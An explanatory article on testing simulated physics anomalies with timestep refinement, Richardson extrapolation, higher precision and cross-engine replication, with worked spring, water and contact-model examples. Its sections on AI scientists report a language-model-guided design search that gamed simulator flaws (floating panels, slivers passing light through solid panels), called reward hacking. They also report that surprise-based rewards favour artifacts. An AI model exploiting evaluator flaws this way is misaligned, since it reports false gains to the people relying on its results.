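# Timestep refinement and cross-engine replication as tests of simulated anomalies

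## What can an anomaly in a simulation turn out to be?

A physics simulator is a program that computes how a physical system changes over time. Its developers start from governing equations, the mathematical laws they want the program to solve, such as Newton's laws for colliding bodies or the heat equation for a warming rod. Engineers use simulators to test designs they cannot afford to build, astronomers use them to follow galaxies over billions of years, and AI researchers now let agents run experiments inside them. Sometimes a run produces a simulated anomaly, a result that appears to contradict an established law or a firm expectation. For example, a ball may bounce higher than the point it fell from, or a closed system may gain energy. Somebody then has to decide whether the result is a discovery or a fault in the computation. When the experimenter is an AI agent that can produce thousands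 of runs, that decision needs a procedure.

### From equations to updates

Most governing equations describe continuous change, while a computer can only do arithmetic on finite lists of numbers. So a simulator moves forward in jumps. Take a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x, velocity v and (in suitable units) acceleration −x. The simplest program picks a timestep Δt, the interval of simulated time that one update covers, and repeats two instructions:

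new x = x + v·Δt

new v = v − x·Δt

In the exact solution, the weight swings forever with constant energy. Squaring and adding the program's two lines shows that every update multiplies the energy by 1 + Δt². With Δt = 0.01, each update adds only one part in ten thousand, but after 10,000 updates, or about sixteen swings, the energy has grown by a factor of 2.7. Someone who saw only the output could mistake this numerical error for evidence that springs violate conservation of energy.

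This growth is a numerical artifact, a feature of the output that comes from how the program computed it and that the exact solution lacks. The arithmetic is correct. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, works through the same effect for the heat equation. Expanding the update rule as a series shows that the program in effect solves the original equation plus leftover terms, which shrink with the timestep and with the square of the grid spacing. In the spring program, the largest leftover term acts like slightly negative friction, pushing weakly in the direction of motion.

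Rounding introduces error, as do finite steps and finite grids. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits, and the lost remainders propagate through later calculations, as *A comprehensive high-order solver verification methodology for free fluid flows* (2017) explains. Many updates also require the program to solve simultaneous equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and it must eventually stop. The solver in Bullet, a widely used physics engine (software that computes the motion and contact of simulated bodies), may return an unfinished answer when it reaches a fixed number of iterations, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021).

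An anomaly can also be a coding mistake. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) reused a published program for solar panels and found several small mistakes in it. In one, which a smaller timestep would not have fixed, the program calculated the angle of light at its second bounce before updating the refractive index for the surface the light was about to hit.

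Contact between solid bodies is another source of error. Two rigid blocks exert no force on each other until they touch, and then exactly enough to stop them overlapping. Solving this exactly is slow and prone to instability, so engines simplify the problem, as *CLASH* (2026) explains. Some replace the round cone of possible friction forces with a flat-sided one, which can make friction point in a slightly wrong direction. Others let the bodies sink into each other a little and push them apart as a spring would. The overlap can be large enough to see. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a drop test with the humanoid robot Atlas in which the engine MuJoCo let the robot sink tens of millimetres into the floor, while Dojo, an engine that solves the full contact problem, kept it above the floor.

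### Three sources of an anomaly

Suppose a program computes every acceleration from Newton's second law, and its output shows a body speeding up with no force on it. That output is not evidence that Newton's law fails in nature, because it was computed, not observed. King (2026) explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a simulation establishes that its output follows, approximately, from the model, its parameters, its initial and boundary conditions and the numerical method. Anything surprising in the output must come from something on that list. A simulation can still help make a case against a law if someone compares it with measurements, but then the measurements provide the evidence.

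Apart from mistakes in reading the output, an apparent violation has three possible sources. It may be a numerical artifact. It may come from a simplification in the model, where the program solves its equations correctly but the equations leave out or soften something in the real world. Or it may be a true consequence of the governing equations that nobody expected. Only the third is a discovery, and because it is a discovery about the equations, it does not overturn the law in the program. Such a discovery can still be very valuable, and several well-known phenomena were first found on a computer.

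One search in the solar-panel project produced an example or a candidate for each source. Brenner and colleagues had a language model rewrite programs that generate panel layouts, and a simulator scored each layout by the energy it would collect in a day. The first excellent layouts, about four times as efficient as a flat panel, had panels hanging in mid-air. The simulator traced light but had no rule that panels need support, so these layouts were the correct output of an incomplete model. After the team penalised floating panels, the search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacked, overlapping panels. The ray tracer's floating-point test missed such thin gaps and boundaries, an artifact that let light pass through solid material.

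With both exploits closed, the search found a south-facing cavity with a dividing wall that collected 2.9% more energy than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area. The gain looks like a real effect of the optics, but it is small and the simulated sun moves in six-minute jumps, so it is worth rechecking with a shorter timestep.

Brenner and colleagues class both the floating panels and the slivers as reward hacking. The two need separating here because they have different remedies. A finer or more precise calculation should expose the slivers, but the panels would still float however much the calculation was refined.

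Identifying the source of an anomaly can take decades when the system is complicated. *Validating the Universe in a Box* (Smeenk and Gallagher, 2020) discusses dark matter simulations that predict far more small satellite galaxies than astronomers have found around the Milky Way. Three explanations remain possible. The surplus may be an artifact of coarse mass resolution or of "force-softening", which weakens gravity at short range so that close encounters do not produce unrealistically large accelerations. The models may leave out relevant physics of ordinary or dark matter. Or the small galaxies may exist but be too faint to spot, though Smeenk and Gallagher describe this possibility as shrinking.

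Whether an anomaly is an artifact or a simplification also depends on which equations are taken as the governing ones. A robot's foot sinking into the floor is an error of method if the engine is meant to solve rigid contact, but part of the exact solution if springy contact is the declared model. In practice, the label matters less than the fact that smaller timesteps cannot remove an overlap that the contact rule itself prescribes.

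### Why a reward for surprise favours artifacts

In this field, an AI scientist is an AI agent that chooses experiments, runs them and reports findings. King remarks that science suits such agents because the physical world does not try to mislead the experimenter. A simulator does not try to mislead either, but it has faults that the physical world lacks, and an agent with a reason to look for them will find them.

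*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose search is rewarded for surprising results. The agent states a hypothesis and asks a language model several times whether it is true. It then runs a program to test the hypothesis on data, shows the model the result and asks again. The answers before and after give two probability distributions for the model's belief, and the agent receives a reward when the average belief crosses a threshold, typically one half. For example, if one answer in ten is "true" before the test and all ten are "true" after it, the average belief under the paper's formula rises from 0.17 to 0.55, which is enough for a reward.

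Agarwal and colleagues ran this method on 21 real-world datasets, where it found 5 to 29% more hypotheses that counted as surprising for the model than rival search methods did. Domain experts also found about two-thirds of a sample surprising. This work did not involve a physics simulator, and the system uses language models to criticise and repair its test code. But the reward doesn't measure whether a result is correct. In a simulator, a spring that wrongly gains energy would get the same reward as a true finding, provided the model came to rate the output as true.

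The odds of a real finding are also poor from the start. A correct run of a program built on a law cannot break that law, so an agent rewarded for broken laws can succeed only on runs that involve an artifact, a simplification or a misreading. An agent rewarded for surprise more broadly can also find true consequences of the law, but these are rare and hard to find, while artifacts cluster under conditions that a search can learn to revisit, such as very thin objects and very fast collisions. The solar-panel search reached such conditions without being instructed to.

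### Worlds where the violation is the right answer

A simulated result that contradicts textbook physics is not necessarily an error, because the simulation may be designed to follow different laws, as in a family of recent benchmarks. One of them, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), has 22 worlds whose particles move under deliberately unfamiliar laws. In the "ether" world everything drifts in a preferred direction. In "oscillator" the attraction between particles periodically becomes repulsion. Another world contains dark particles that the agent cannot see. The agent learns from the opening prompt that the laws may differ from our own, but gets no hint of how.

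The agent works in rounds, up to 16 in the runs the paper prints. In each round it places test particles, chooses their starting velocities and the measurement times, and receives noisy trajectories. At the end it submits a short written explanation and a piece of code that predicts motion. The agent passes if the code's normalised error on unseen trajectories is below 10% and a separate language model, using a rubric written by human experts, scores the explanation at 0.9 or more out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the eleven models that Wiemann and colleagues tested, passed 26% of worlds on a single attempt and half when given five attempts.

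In these worlds, many of the usual signs of a simulation error appear when nothing is wrong. The simulator stores how strongly a particle produces a force separately from how strongly it responds to one. In two of the worlds, the agent's probes respond to forces but produce none. This breaks Newton's third law, and with it the conservation of momentum, by design. A filter that rejected every run with drifting momentum would reject the correct answer. The simulator also contains a small softening term to avoid numerical instability, which should weaken the force at very short range. An agent that probed close enough could find this second departure from textbook physics, but this one would not be part of the answer.

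In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea in MuJoCo, using 14 scenes of balls and boxes in a room, each with one altered law. A robotics engineer would mistake some of these laws for engine bugs. In one scene, whenever two balls separate after a collision, the program multiplies both velocities by 1.8. In another, every third contact between the red ball and the blue one throws both of them upward.

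In one scene, the intended law is defined per update, so a test that varied the timestep would flag it as an artifact. While a ball is over a yellow tile, the program multiplies its velocity by 1.0015 at every update, over most of the range of speeds. With the scene's timestep of 0.002 seconds, and ignoring friction, the ball slightly more than doubles its speed each second. If the timestep were halved and the multiplier left unchanged, the speed would grow about 4.5-fold each second instead.

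The same study included a scene with ordinary physics as a control. The judging model rejected 36.1% of the reports that twelve language models wrote on this scene, because they falsely claimed that physical laws had been altered or explained normal behaviour without support. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a decorative grey tile had low friction because a pushed ball travelled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. The simulator had computed the motion correctly, so checks on the simulator would not catch this kind of experimental error.

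Unlike these benchmarks, PhysGym leaves the laws of physics unchanged. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) turns 97 physics problems into small programs that an agent can query a limited number of times, and varies how much the agent knows in advance. At the first level the agent gets a full description of the set-up, while at the fourth it gets no description and names such as "mass" are replaced with anonymous labels. The underlying equation is the same at every level. An agent at the fourth level has little to be surprised by because it doesn't know which law to expect, whereas an agent in DiscoverPhysics ought to expect surprises. In both settings, surprise measures how far a result is from the agent's beliefs and doesn't show whether the program solved its equations correctly.

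### Verification, validation and the four checks

Engineers call that last question validation, which asks whether a program's equations are the right ones for the world. They distinguish it from verification, which asks whether the program solves those equations correctly. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) describes verification as primarily a matter of mathematics and validation as primarily a matter of physics. Verification compares a computation with exact or highly accurate solutions, while validation compares it with experimental data. The slivers in the solar-panel search were a failure of verification, and the floating panels were a failure of validation that required knowledge of actual buildings to recognize.

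Roy further divides verification into two kinds. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program, and for smooth problems a team can generally do it once for a given set of options. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run, so the team must repeat it for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones. An engine's good record therefore does not show that a new anomaly is free of error, especially if the anomaly involves collisions, which are not smooth.

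Four checks are in common use or within easy reach:

- Timestep refinement repeats the run with successively smaller timesteps to see whether the result settles, and on what.
- Higher precision repeats it with more digits in every number, which exposes results that depend on rounding.
- Solver substitution keeps the governing equations and changes the numerical method.
- Cross-engine replication rebuilds the experiment in a separately written physics engine to see whether the result recurs.

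All four checks belong to verification. Even replication in another engine, which usually brings in a different contact model, compares one computation with another, not with a measurement, so a result can pass every check and still be false of the world. Because the checks only compare computations, they require no view about which law is true and can be used where surprise cannot. They do require control over how the simulation is computed. In DiscoverPhysics, the user can choose among six numerical methods but the agent cannot, and the agents in the MuJoCo rooms have no command for changing the timestep. An agent with that control could have settled the spring case quickly, because cutting Δt from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the energy growth over the same simulated time from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 1.1.

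## How does timestep refinement expose an artifact?

The timestep is part of the program, not of the spring it simulates, so if a result changes when the experimenter makes the step smaller, at least part of that result came from the computation. In timestep refinement, the experimenter repeats the simulation with smaller steps and uses the change in the anomaly between runs to estimate how much of it would remain as the step approached zero. The spring program from the previous section is simple enough to show the whole procedure with exact numbers.

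### The spring, worked in full

That program uses the explicit Euler method, which computes each new value entirely from the old ones. It took the spring's angular frequency ω to be 1. For any other ω, and with h for the timestep, its first line stays the same and its second becomes

new v = v − h·ω²·x

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². After one update this becomes

(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)² = (1 + ω²h²)·(v² + ω²x²)

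because the cross terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv cancel. Every update therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h², wherever the weight is in its swing. To reach a time T the program needs T/h updates, so it ends with (1 + ω²h²)^(T/h) times the starting energy. For small steps this is close to e^(ω²hT), which approaches 1 as h approaches zero.

The table gives results for ω = 1 and T = 10, about one and a half swings. Its last two columns use formulas explained below.

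| Timestep h | Updates | Final energy ÷ initial energy | Estimated order p | Extrapolated ratio at h = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.705 | | |
| 0.05 | 200 | 1.648 | | |
| 0.025 | 400 | 1.284 | 1.54 | 1.093 |
| 0.0125 | 800 | 1.133 | 1.27 | 1.026 |
| 0.00625 | 1,600 | 1.064 | 1.14 | 1.007 |

The first run appears to create extra energy equal to 170% of the original amount. Repeatedly halving the timestep reduces this surplus to 65%, 28%, 13% and then 6%. A real source of energy would not shrink with the timestep, which suggests that the surplus is an artifact.

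### Order of accuracy and the three-run estimate

How fast an error should fade as the timestep h shrinks depends on the method. *Verifying Numerical Convergence Rates* defines a method as having order of accuracy p if its error is at most C·h^p for some constant C once h is small enough. Halving the step halves the error of a first-order method and quarters the error of a second-order method. Euler's method is first-order. In the spring simulation, each update adds an energy error proportional to h², but the number of updates grows as 1/h, so the total error is proportional to h.

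An experimenter with a surprising result does not know the exact answer and so cannot measure the error directly. Three runs get round this. Suppose that each result is roughly f₀ + C·h^p, where f₀ is the unknown value at zero step, and call the results f₃, f₂ and f₁, from the coarsest to the finest, with the step halving each time. Subtracting one result from the next removes f₀, and dividing the two differences removes C:

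(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁) ≈ 2^p

The base-2 logarithm of that ratio estimates p. Richardson extrapolation then uses p to estimate the value at zero step:

f₀ ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (2^p − 1)

For the runs with timesteps of 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125, the energy ratio changes by 0.364 and then 0.151 between successive runs. The ratio of these differences is 2.41, so p is about 1.27, and the extrapolated energy ratio is 1.133 − 0.151/1.41, or 1.026. This is less than 3% too high, compared with 13% for the finest run.

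Roache's grid convergence index (GCI) turns the same differences into an error band, as NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial for fluid engineers, explains. Despite its name, the index works for timesteps too:

GCI = F · |(f₁ − f₂) / f₁| / (r^p − 1)

Here r is the ratio between successive steps or cell sizes, and F is a safety factor, 1.25 for three or more runs and 3 for only two. Dividing by r^p − 1 accounts for the step ratio, since an experimenter can make two runs agree as closely as desired by choosing almost equal steps. In the tutorial's example, three grids for an air inlet give pressure recoveries of 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The estimated order is 1.79, compared with a theoretical 2, and the extrapolated value is 0.9713 with an error band of about 0.1%.

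In the spring example, an agent that stopped after the three coarsest runs would extrapolate to 1.093 and compute a band of 18.6% around its finest result. The lower edge of that band is 1.045, above the exact value of 1, so the agent could wrongly report, with an error bar, that springs create energy. The warning sign is the observed order of convergence, p, which should be close to 1 for Euler's method but is 1.54 for those runs. A fourth run lowers p to 1.27, and the new band just includes the exact answer, which lies 11.7% below the finest result while the band extends 11.8% below it.

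The NPARC Alliance also recommends checking that the index for the two coarser runs is about r^p times the index for the two finer ones. But if p is calculated from the same three runs, the ratio of the two sides is always f₁/f₂. In the inlet example this is 0.97050/0.96854, or 1.002, which shows only that the two finest results are close together. Comparing p with the method's known order or adding a fourth run is more informative.

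These formulas work only in the asymptotic range, where the leading error term C·h^p outweighs all the later ones. Phillips and Roy (2014) make this a condition of Richardson extrapolation. For the spring, the range depends on ω²hT, not on h alone, so a longer simulation needs a smaller step. In an example from *Verifying Numerical Convergence Rates*, a second-order rule for areas under curves gives p = 2.01 on the first estimate for a gentle sine wave. For a wave that oscillates 31 times as fast, the first estimate is 3.89, the second does not exist because the differences have opposite signs, and only the fifth, 2.03, is close to 2. Lockard, writing about fluid simulations at NASA, cites Oberkampf and Blottner's observation that the expected order often appears only once the error is as small as 0.1%.

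### The rule for an anomaly claim

To pass a timestep refinement test, a simulated anomaly's size must converge to a non-zero value at roughly the expected rate as the step shrinks. If the size approaches zero, as in the spring example, the anomaly is an artifact. If it seems to converge but at the wrong rate, the result is inconclusive and the experimenter needs smaller steps. An anomaly that passes the test may still be an artifact, because some methods converge to a wrong value.

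"Size" here means the size of the anomaly itself, such as the energy surplus, not of a larger total that contains it. If a surplus of 0.01% disappeared between one run and the next, the total energy would change by only 0.01%. Even a well-chosen quantity can distort the estimate of p if the program computes it by summing other results. Salas and Atkins, in *On Problems Associated with Grid Convergence of Functionals*, found that the summation error can mix with the method's error and give a wrong order.

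An experimenter also has to know how fast the error should shrink as the timestep does. Developers can establish this rate in advance on problems with known answers. CliMA's *Algorithm Convergence Order* describes automated tests that do this for a climate-modelling group's library of time-stepping methods. The tests run each method at several step sizes and fit the slope of the error against step size. A method passes if the slope matches the theoretical order within the slope's uncertainty, which may not exceed a tenth of that order.

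### Two anomalies in simulated water

A case from chemistry shows both possible outcomes. Under equipartition, a law of classical statistical physics, every independent way of moving has the same average kinetic energy at equilibrium. The drifting and spinning of rigid water molecules should therefore correspond to the same temperature. Asthagiri and Beck, two researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, investigated this after one of them noticed that simulations of very cold water were running about 1 K below their set temperature. In *Equilibration between Translational and Rotational Modes in Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2023), they measured the two temperatures separately in a box of 2,006 molecules.

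At a timestep of 3 femtoseconds (fs, 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the drifting motion was 5.3 K hotter than the spinning motion. The gap was 2.1 K at 2 fs, a common choice in the field, and 0.4 K at 1 fs. At 0.5 fs, any remaining gap was no larger than about the statistical error. Halving the step from 3 to 1.5 fs divided the gap by 4.4, close to the factor of 4 that a second-order method should give. This shrinkage at about the expected rate shows that the apparent violation was an artifact.

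The artifact arises because hydrogen is light. Most of a water molecule's mass is in the oxygen atom, so a small torque turns the molecule quickly, and long timesteps track that rotation poorly. Chemists had adopted long steps because rigid molecules have no fast internal vibrations to track, but Asthagiri and Beck found that rotation changes about as fast as those vibrations do. They also ran a second software package, which gave nearly the same gap at 1 and 2 fs. Agreement between the two programs would therefore have supported the false result that a smaller step exposed.

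The error affected some quantities more than others. The energy needed to open a small cavity in the water was about the same at 0.5 and 2 fs at room temperature. The researchers calculated the entropy change for the same process from how that energy varied with temperature, and it differed by nearly half between the two timesteps. An agent that checked only the first quantity at a smaller timestep would not have tested a claim about the second.

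Water also has a real anomaly. Most liquids become steadily denser as they cool, but water is densest at about 4°C (277 K) and expands below that. Asthagiri, Pinheiro dos Santos and Beck (2025), in *Equipartition and the temperature of maximum density of TIP4/2005 water*, tested whether this anomaly survives timestep refinement, using a standard water model and 32,768 molecules. The density peaked at 269 K with 4 fs steps, 273 K with 2 fs, and 277 K with both 0.5 and 0.25 fs, so the peak persisted and its temperature settled as the steps got shorter. That temperature also agreed with experiment, but the agreement tested the water model rather than the timestep. An earlier group had reported 277 K, with an uncertainty of 3 K, using 2 fs steps, so matching experiment had not shown that the step was short enough.

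### Runs that settle too early

Many simulators divide space into cells and time into steps, and both divisions introduce error. Suppose the grid makes a result wrong by 5% and the timestep adds another 0.4%. Halving the timestep twice changes the output by only about 0.3%, so the result seems to have settled even though the 5% error remains. *On the Spatial and Temporal Order of Convergence of Hyperbolic PDEs* (2021) studies this joint effect for equations that describe waves and flows. For these equations, the observed order of convergence can depend on whether the experimenter refines the grid and timestep together or separately.

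Developers can isolate the timestep error by choosing a suitable test problem. One test of *Vidyut3d* (2025), a solver for electrically charged gases, switched off all transport between cells, leaving a simple exponential decay with a known solution. The solver was first-order accurate with one correction pass per timestep and second-order accurate with two or more. An agent usually cannot switch off transport when testing an anomaly, because transport may be what produces it. It can instead refine the grid along with the timestep. The timestep tests for Notus, a fluid solver, use this method to keep spatial error out of the results.

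Some artifacts persist as the timestep shrinks and disappear only once it falls below a threshold. Consider a population u that grows at the rate u(1 − u) and so levels off at 1. Euler's method with a step of 2.4 instead alternates forever between 1.19 and 0.64. With a step of 2.2, it alternates between 1.16 and 0.75. The oscillation dies out only when the step is below 2. To someone who compared only 2.4 and 2.2, the cycle would seem robust, with a slightly different size at each step. These steps are far too long for such a simple equation, but in a large flow simulation nobody knows the threshold in advance. Yee and co-authors documented spurious behaviour in fluid simulations that became apparent only after extensive refinement.

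Coarse runs can show a high order of accuracy by accident. *On False Accuracy Verification of UMUSCL Scheme* (2020) describes a fluid method that appeared to be third-order accurate on coarse grids but lost that order on finer ones. An earlier paper had already reported the false third-order result.

### Correct programs that fail the test

The opposite mistake is to reject a sound calculation because it converges at the wrong rate. Nishikawa (2023) deliberately produced an example in *On Pitfalls in Accuracy Verification Using Time-Dependent Problems*. The program simulated a quantity carried along a line at constant speed, on grids of 8 to 256 cells. Its treatments of space and time were both second-order when tested separately. Nishikawa then ran the whole program for a single step of 10⁻⁸ time units, so short that the timestep error was negligible. On irregular grids, the remaining error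 shrank only in proportion to the cell width, as if the program were first-order.

In a cell with unevenly spaced neighbours, the program introduces new error at a rate proportional to the cell width. The flow also carries error out of the cell, in a time proportional to the cell width. Once these two processes balance, the error in the cell is the rate multiplied by the time, so it shrinks with the square of the width. A single tiny step leaves no time for this balance, so the error shrinks only in proportion to the width. Nishikawa recommends letting the flow cross about one cell per step and running for at least as long as one step on the coarsest grid, or about five times that to be safe. The errors in the failed test were extremely small, so an agent that looked only at the order of accuracy would have thrown out a very accurate result and searched for a bug that did not exist.

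A simpler mistake has a similar effect. If the final time is not a whole number of timesteps, the runs stop at slightly different times, and the method appears to be first order whatever its true order. *Verifying Numerical Convergence Rates* therefore advises programmers to set the number of steps and calculate the timestep from it.

Collisions cause a harder problem because the error may not vary smoothly with the step size. The same notes apply their second-order area rule to a V-shaped curve, where the error depends on where the point of the V falls between two grid points. That position changes with every refinement, so successive estimates of p come out as 4.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.4 and 3.7. A bouncing ball has the same problem because the moment of impact falls at a different place within a step each time the step size changes. For an anomaly in a collision, it makes more sense to run many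 step sizes and check whether the results converge than to rely on one three-run estimate.

CliMA notes that at very small timesteps, limited numerical precision stops the error from falling further. Testing an anomaly about the size of the remaining error requires higher precision as well as smaller steps.

### Chaotic motion

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. A handful of tumbling blocks can be chaotic, so a tiny timestep error early in the run may determine which block lands on top. If differences grow as e^(λt), a method of order p with step size h has an error of roughly C·h^p·e^(λt). Halving the step then keeps two runs in agreement for only p·ln 2/λ longer. With a first-order method and differences that grow by a factor of e every second, each halving adds about 0.7 seconds. Ten more seconds of agreement would require steps about 22,000 times smaller.

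In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared five physics engines: Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, PhysX and the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE). For each engine, they first computed a long reference run with a timestep of 1/64 of a millisecond. They then restarted the simulation from points along that run with longer timesteps, up to 32 milliseconds, and measured how far the bodies departed from the reference run over a short interval. They kept the interval short because, over a longer one, further departure might be physically correct behaviour from a slightly different position. The method measures how well an engine agrees with its own reference run, so it does not measure any error in the contact model.

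As the timestep shrinks, averages can converge even when individual paths do not. The two finest water simulations gave the same density at each temperature, although no one would expect a particular molecule to follow the same path in both. An agent whose anomaly appears in one chaotic run should therefore restate it as a frequency or an average over many runs before refining the timestep. The statistical noise in that measure must be smaller than the effect. Asthagiri and Beck collected 10 million steps at each setting, which reduced the uncertainty in each temperature to about 0.04 K and let them detect a gap of 0.4 K. With an uncertainty of 1 K, they could have concluded that the gap had already vanished at a step of 1 fs.

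### When a smaller step changes the material

In many physics engines, the timestep affects which equations the program solves as well as how accurately it solves them. Erez and colleagues had a simulated robot hand grip a capsule while the arm swung, and looked for the longest step at which the hand kept hold of it. The limit was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo (which they develop), 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. The hand held the capsule in every engine they tested when the steps were small enough, so the drops at longer steps were artifacts. They write that with longer steps the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model".

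In ODE, the formulas show how this can happen. The engine has two settings for the softness of a contact. The error reduction parameter (ERP) is the fraction of any overlap that the engine tries to remove in the next step. Constraint force mixing (CFM) lets the bodies violate the contact rule in proportion to the force needed to enforce it. Catto, who wrote the engine Box2D, recalls in a 2011 talk, *Soft Constraints*, taking these settings at first for fudge factors and later discovering that they have a proper mathematical basis. They are equivalent to a spring with stiffness k and a damper with strength c, and ODE's *Manual* gives the conversion:

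ERP = h·k / (h·k + c)

CFM = 1 / (h·k + c)

Dividing ERP by CFM and solving for stiffness gives k = ERP/(h·CFM), where h is the timestep. Halving the timestep without changing ERP or CFM therefore doubles the contact's stiffness, while the damping, c = (1 − ERP)/CFM, stays the same.

Suppose a one-kilogram block rests on a single contact point, with ERP at its default of 0.2, CFM at 0.001 and a step of 0.01 seconds. The contact stiffness is 20,000 newtons per metre, and the block sinks 0.49 millimetres into the floor. At a step of 0.005 seconds, the stiffness is 40,000 and the block sinks 0.25 millimetres. The overlap halves each time the step does, as a first-order artifact would. If the floor is supposed to be rigid, the overlap is indeed an artifact. If the floor is supposed to be a rubber mat, however, the smaller step has made the mat stiffer, and any real effect that depends on its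 softness will fade too. To keep the same mat at the smaller step, the experimenter must change ERP to 0.111 and CFM to 0.00111.

An agent that refines the timestep for only the interesting part of a run could create the kind of anomaly it is trying to test. A resting object settles at a depth that depends on the timestep, so its resting position moves whenever the timestep changes. According to the manual, the object will jitter and may well gain energy.

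Position-based dynamics, a method popular in games for cloth and soft bodies, depends even more strongly on the timestep. Instead of computing spring forces, it moves the points of an object directly towards positions that satisfy rules such as "these two points stay one metre apart", often correcting only a fraction of the discrepancy in each step. A given shift within a step of length h corresponds to an acceleration proportional to 1/h², so for one small correction per step, halving the step makes the material about four times as stiff. *XPBD* (Macklin, Müller and Chentanez, 2016) describes the material as becoming arbitrarily stiff as the step shrinks or the number of correction passes per step rises.

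XPBD gives each rule a compliance α, the inverse of a physical stiffness, and uses α/h² in the calculation, which cancels the dependence on the timestep h. In a test on a spring stretched to one and a half times its natural length, the period and damping depended heavily on the number of passes under the older method, while XPBD closely followed the exact solution whatever the timestep and number of passes. If a cloth simulated with the older method stiffens under refinement, the stiffening may therefore be an artifact of that method. The same observation under XPBD would deserve more attention.

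Fluid solvers can have the same property. *Segregated Runge-Kutta schemes for the time integration of the incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* (2025) concerns methods that add a stabilising term to the pressure calculation, with coefficients that change when the timestep is reduced. Before refining the timestep, an agent needs to find out which settings the program applies per step and convert them to physical units. The yellow tile in Yang and colleagues' MuJoCo rooms, which multiplied a ball's velocity at every update, is an extreme example of such a setting.

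### The cost of refinement

Halving the timestep doubles the number of updates and so roughly doubles the computing time. If the experimenter also halves the cell width of a three-dimensional grid, there are eight times as many cells and the computing time rises sixteenfold. A test that starts from the original run and refines twice takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 times as much computing time as the original run if only the timestep changes, and 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 times as much if the cell width changes too.

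Adding coarser runs takes far less computation than adding finer ones. If the original run serves as the finest, two coarser runs, each doubling the timestep, add 75% to its computing time, or less than 7% if a three-dimensional grid is coarsened as well. For grids, NPARC Alliance similarly suggests building the finest one first and removing every other line to make the coarser ones. The coarser runs are useful only if they still lie in the asymptotic range, and judging where that range begins takes skill.

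The order of the method also affects how much computation refinement takes. To reduce an error tenfold, a first-order method needs steps ten times smaller, while a second-order method needs them only about three times smaller. Contact between bodies removes much of this advantage. Erez and colleagues found that a higher-order method in MuJoCo was orders of magnitude more accurate for a smoothly swinging chain, but did not seem to help once bodies were touching. Collision artifacts are therefore among those that take the most computation to remove by refinement.

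Researchers also keep using long steps to save computing time, since moving a water simulation from 2 fs to 0.5 fs quadruples it. Some make hydrogen atoms artificially heavy, which slows the molecules' rotation and lets them use steps of 4 fs. *Consequences of the failure of equipartition for the p-V behavior* (2024) reports that the heavier atoms help somewhat, but that simulations with the usual long steps still violate equipartition. Rahman and Stillinger, who pioneered the simulation of liquid water in 1971, used a step of about 0.4 fs on far slower computers. They chose it after testing step sizes on two molecules.

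## What do higher precision and a different solver add?

Refining the timestep does not change the number of digits the computer keeps or the method that turns the governing equations into updates, and both can also cause errors. An experimenter can test either one by changing it and keeping the rest of the run the same.

### Rounding and the smallest useful timestep

After each arithmetic operation, a computer rounds the exact result to the nearest number it can store. How coarsely it rounds depends on the number format and is usually measured by machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can hold. Single precision keeps 23 binary digits after the leading 1, so its machine epsilon is 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Double precision keeps 52, which gives about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The two formats hold roughly 7 and 16 decimal digits.

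The gap widens as the numbers grow. Around 1,000 in single precision, neighbouring numbers are 0.000061 apart. Suppose a simulated cart 1,000 metres from the origin rolls at exactly 1 centimetre per second, and the program adds speed times timestep to its position at every update. Each new position has to land on a multiple of 0.061 millimetres:

| Timestep (s) | Exact advance per update (mm) | Advance after rounding (mm) | Apparent speed (cm/s) |
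| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.183 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.122 | 1.22 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.061 | 1.22 |
| 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that compared only the steps of 0.01 and 0.005 seconds would find the same 22% excess speed twice and might think the result had converged. At 0.0025 seconds the cart stops. In double precision the speed is 1.00 in all four runs. Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023) warn of this kind of stalling when short timesteps meet low precision, in *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision*. The problem matters for engines that run in single precision, such as PhysX.

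Even when nothing stalls, rounding errors add up, and a smaller timestep means more of them. In the spring program from the previous section, run to time 10, Euler's method creates an energy surplus of about 10h for small steps h. If every update also adds a rounding error of 10⁻⁷, always in the same direction, the 10/h updates add 10⁻⁶/h. The total, 10h + 10⁻⁶/h, is smallest at a step of about 0.0003, where it is 0.6%. A step ten times smaller raises it to 3%. In practice rounding errors partly cancel, so the real minimum is usually lower and comes at a smaller step. In double precision the same worst-case estimate puts the best step near 10⁻⁸, and few experimenters will use a step that small.

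A rerun at higher precision should keep the same timestep, solver and inputs. If the anomaly shrinks or moves, rounding contributed to it. One constant or library routine left in single precision can limit the accuracy of the whole calculation. The test is becoming slower on hardware built for AI. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) note in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* that the move from Nvidia's HGX B200 system to the B300 cut double-precision throughput by about 97%.

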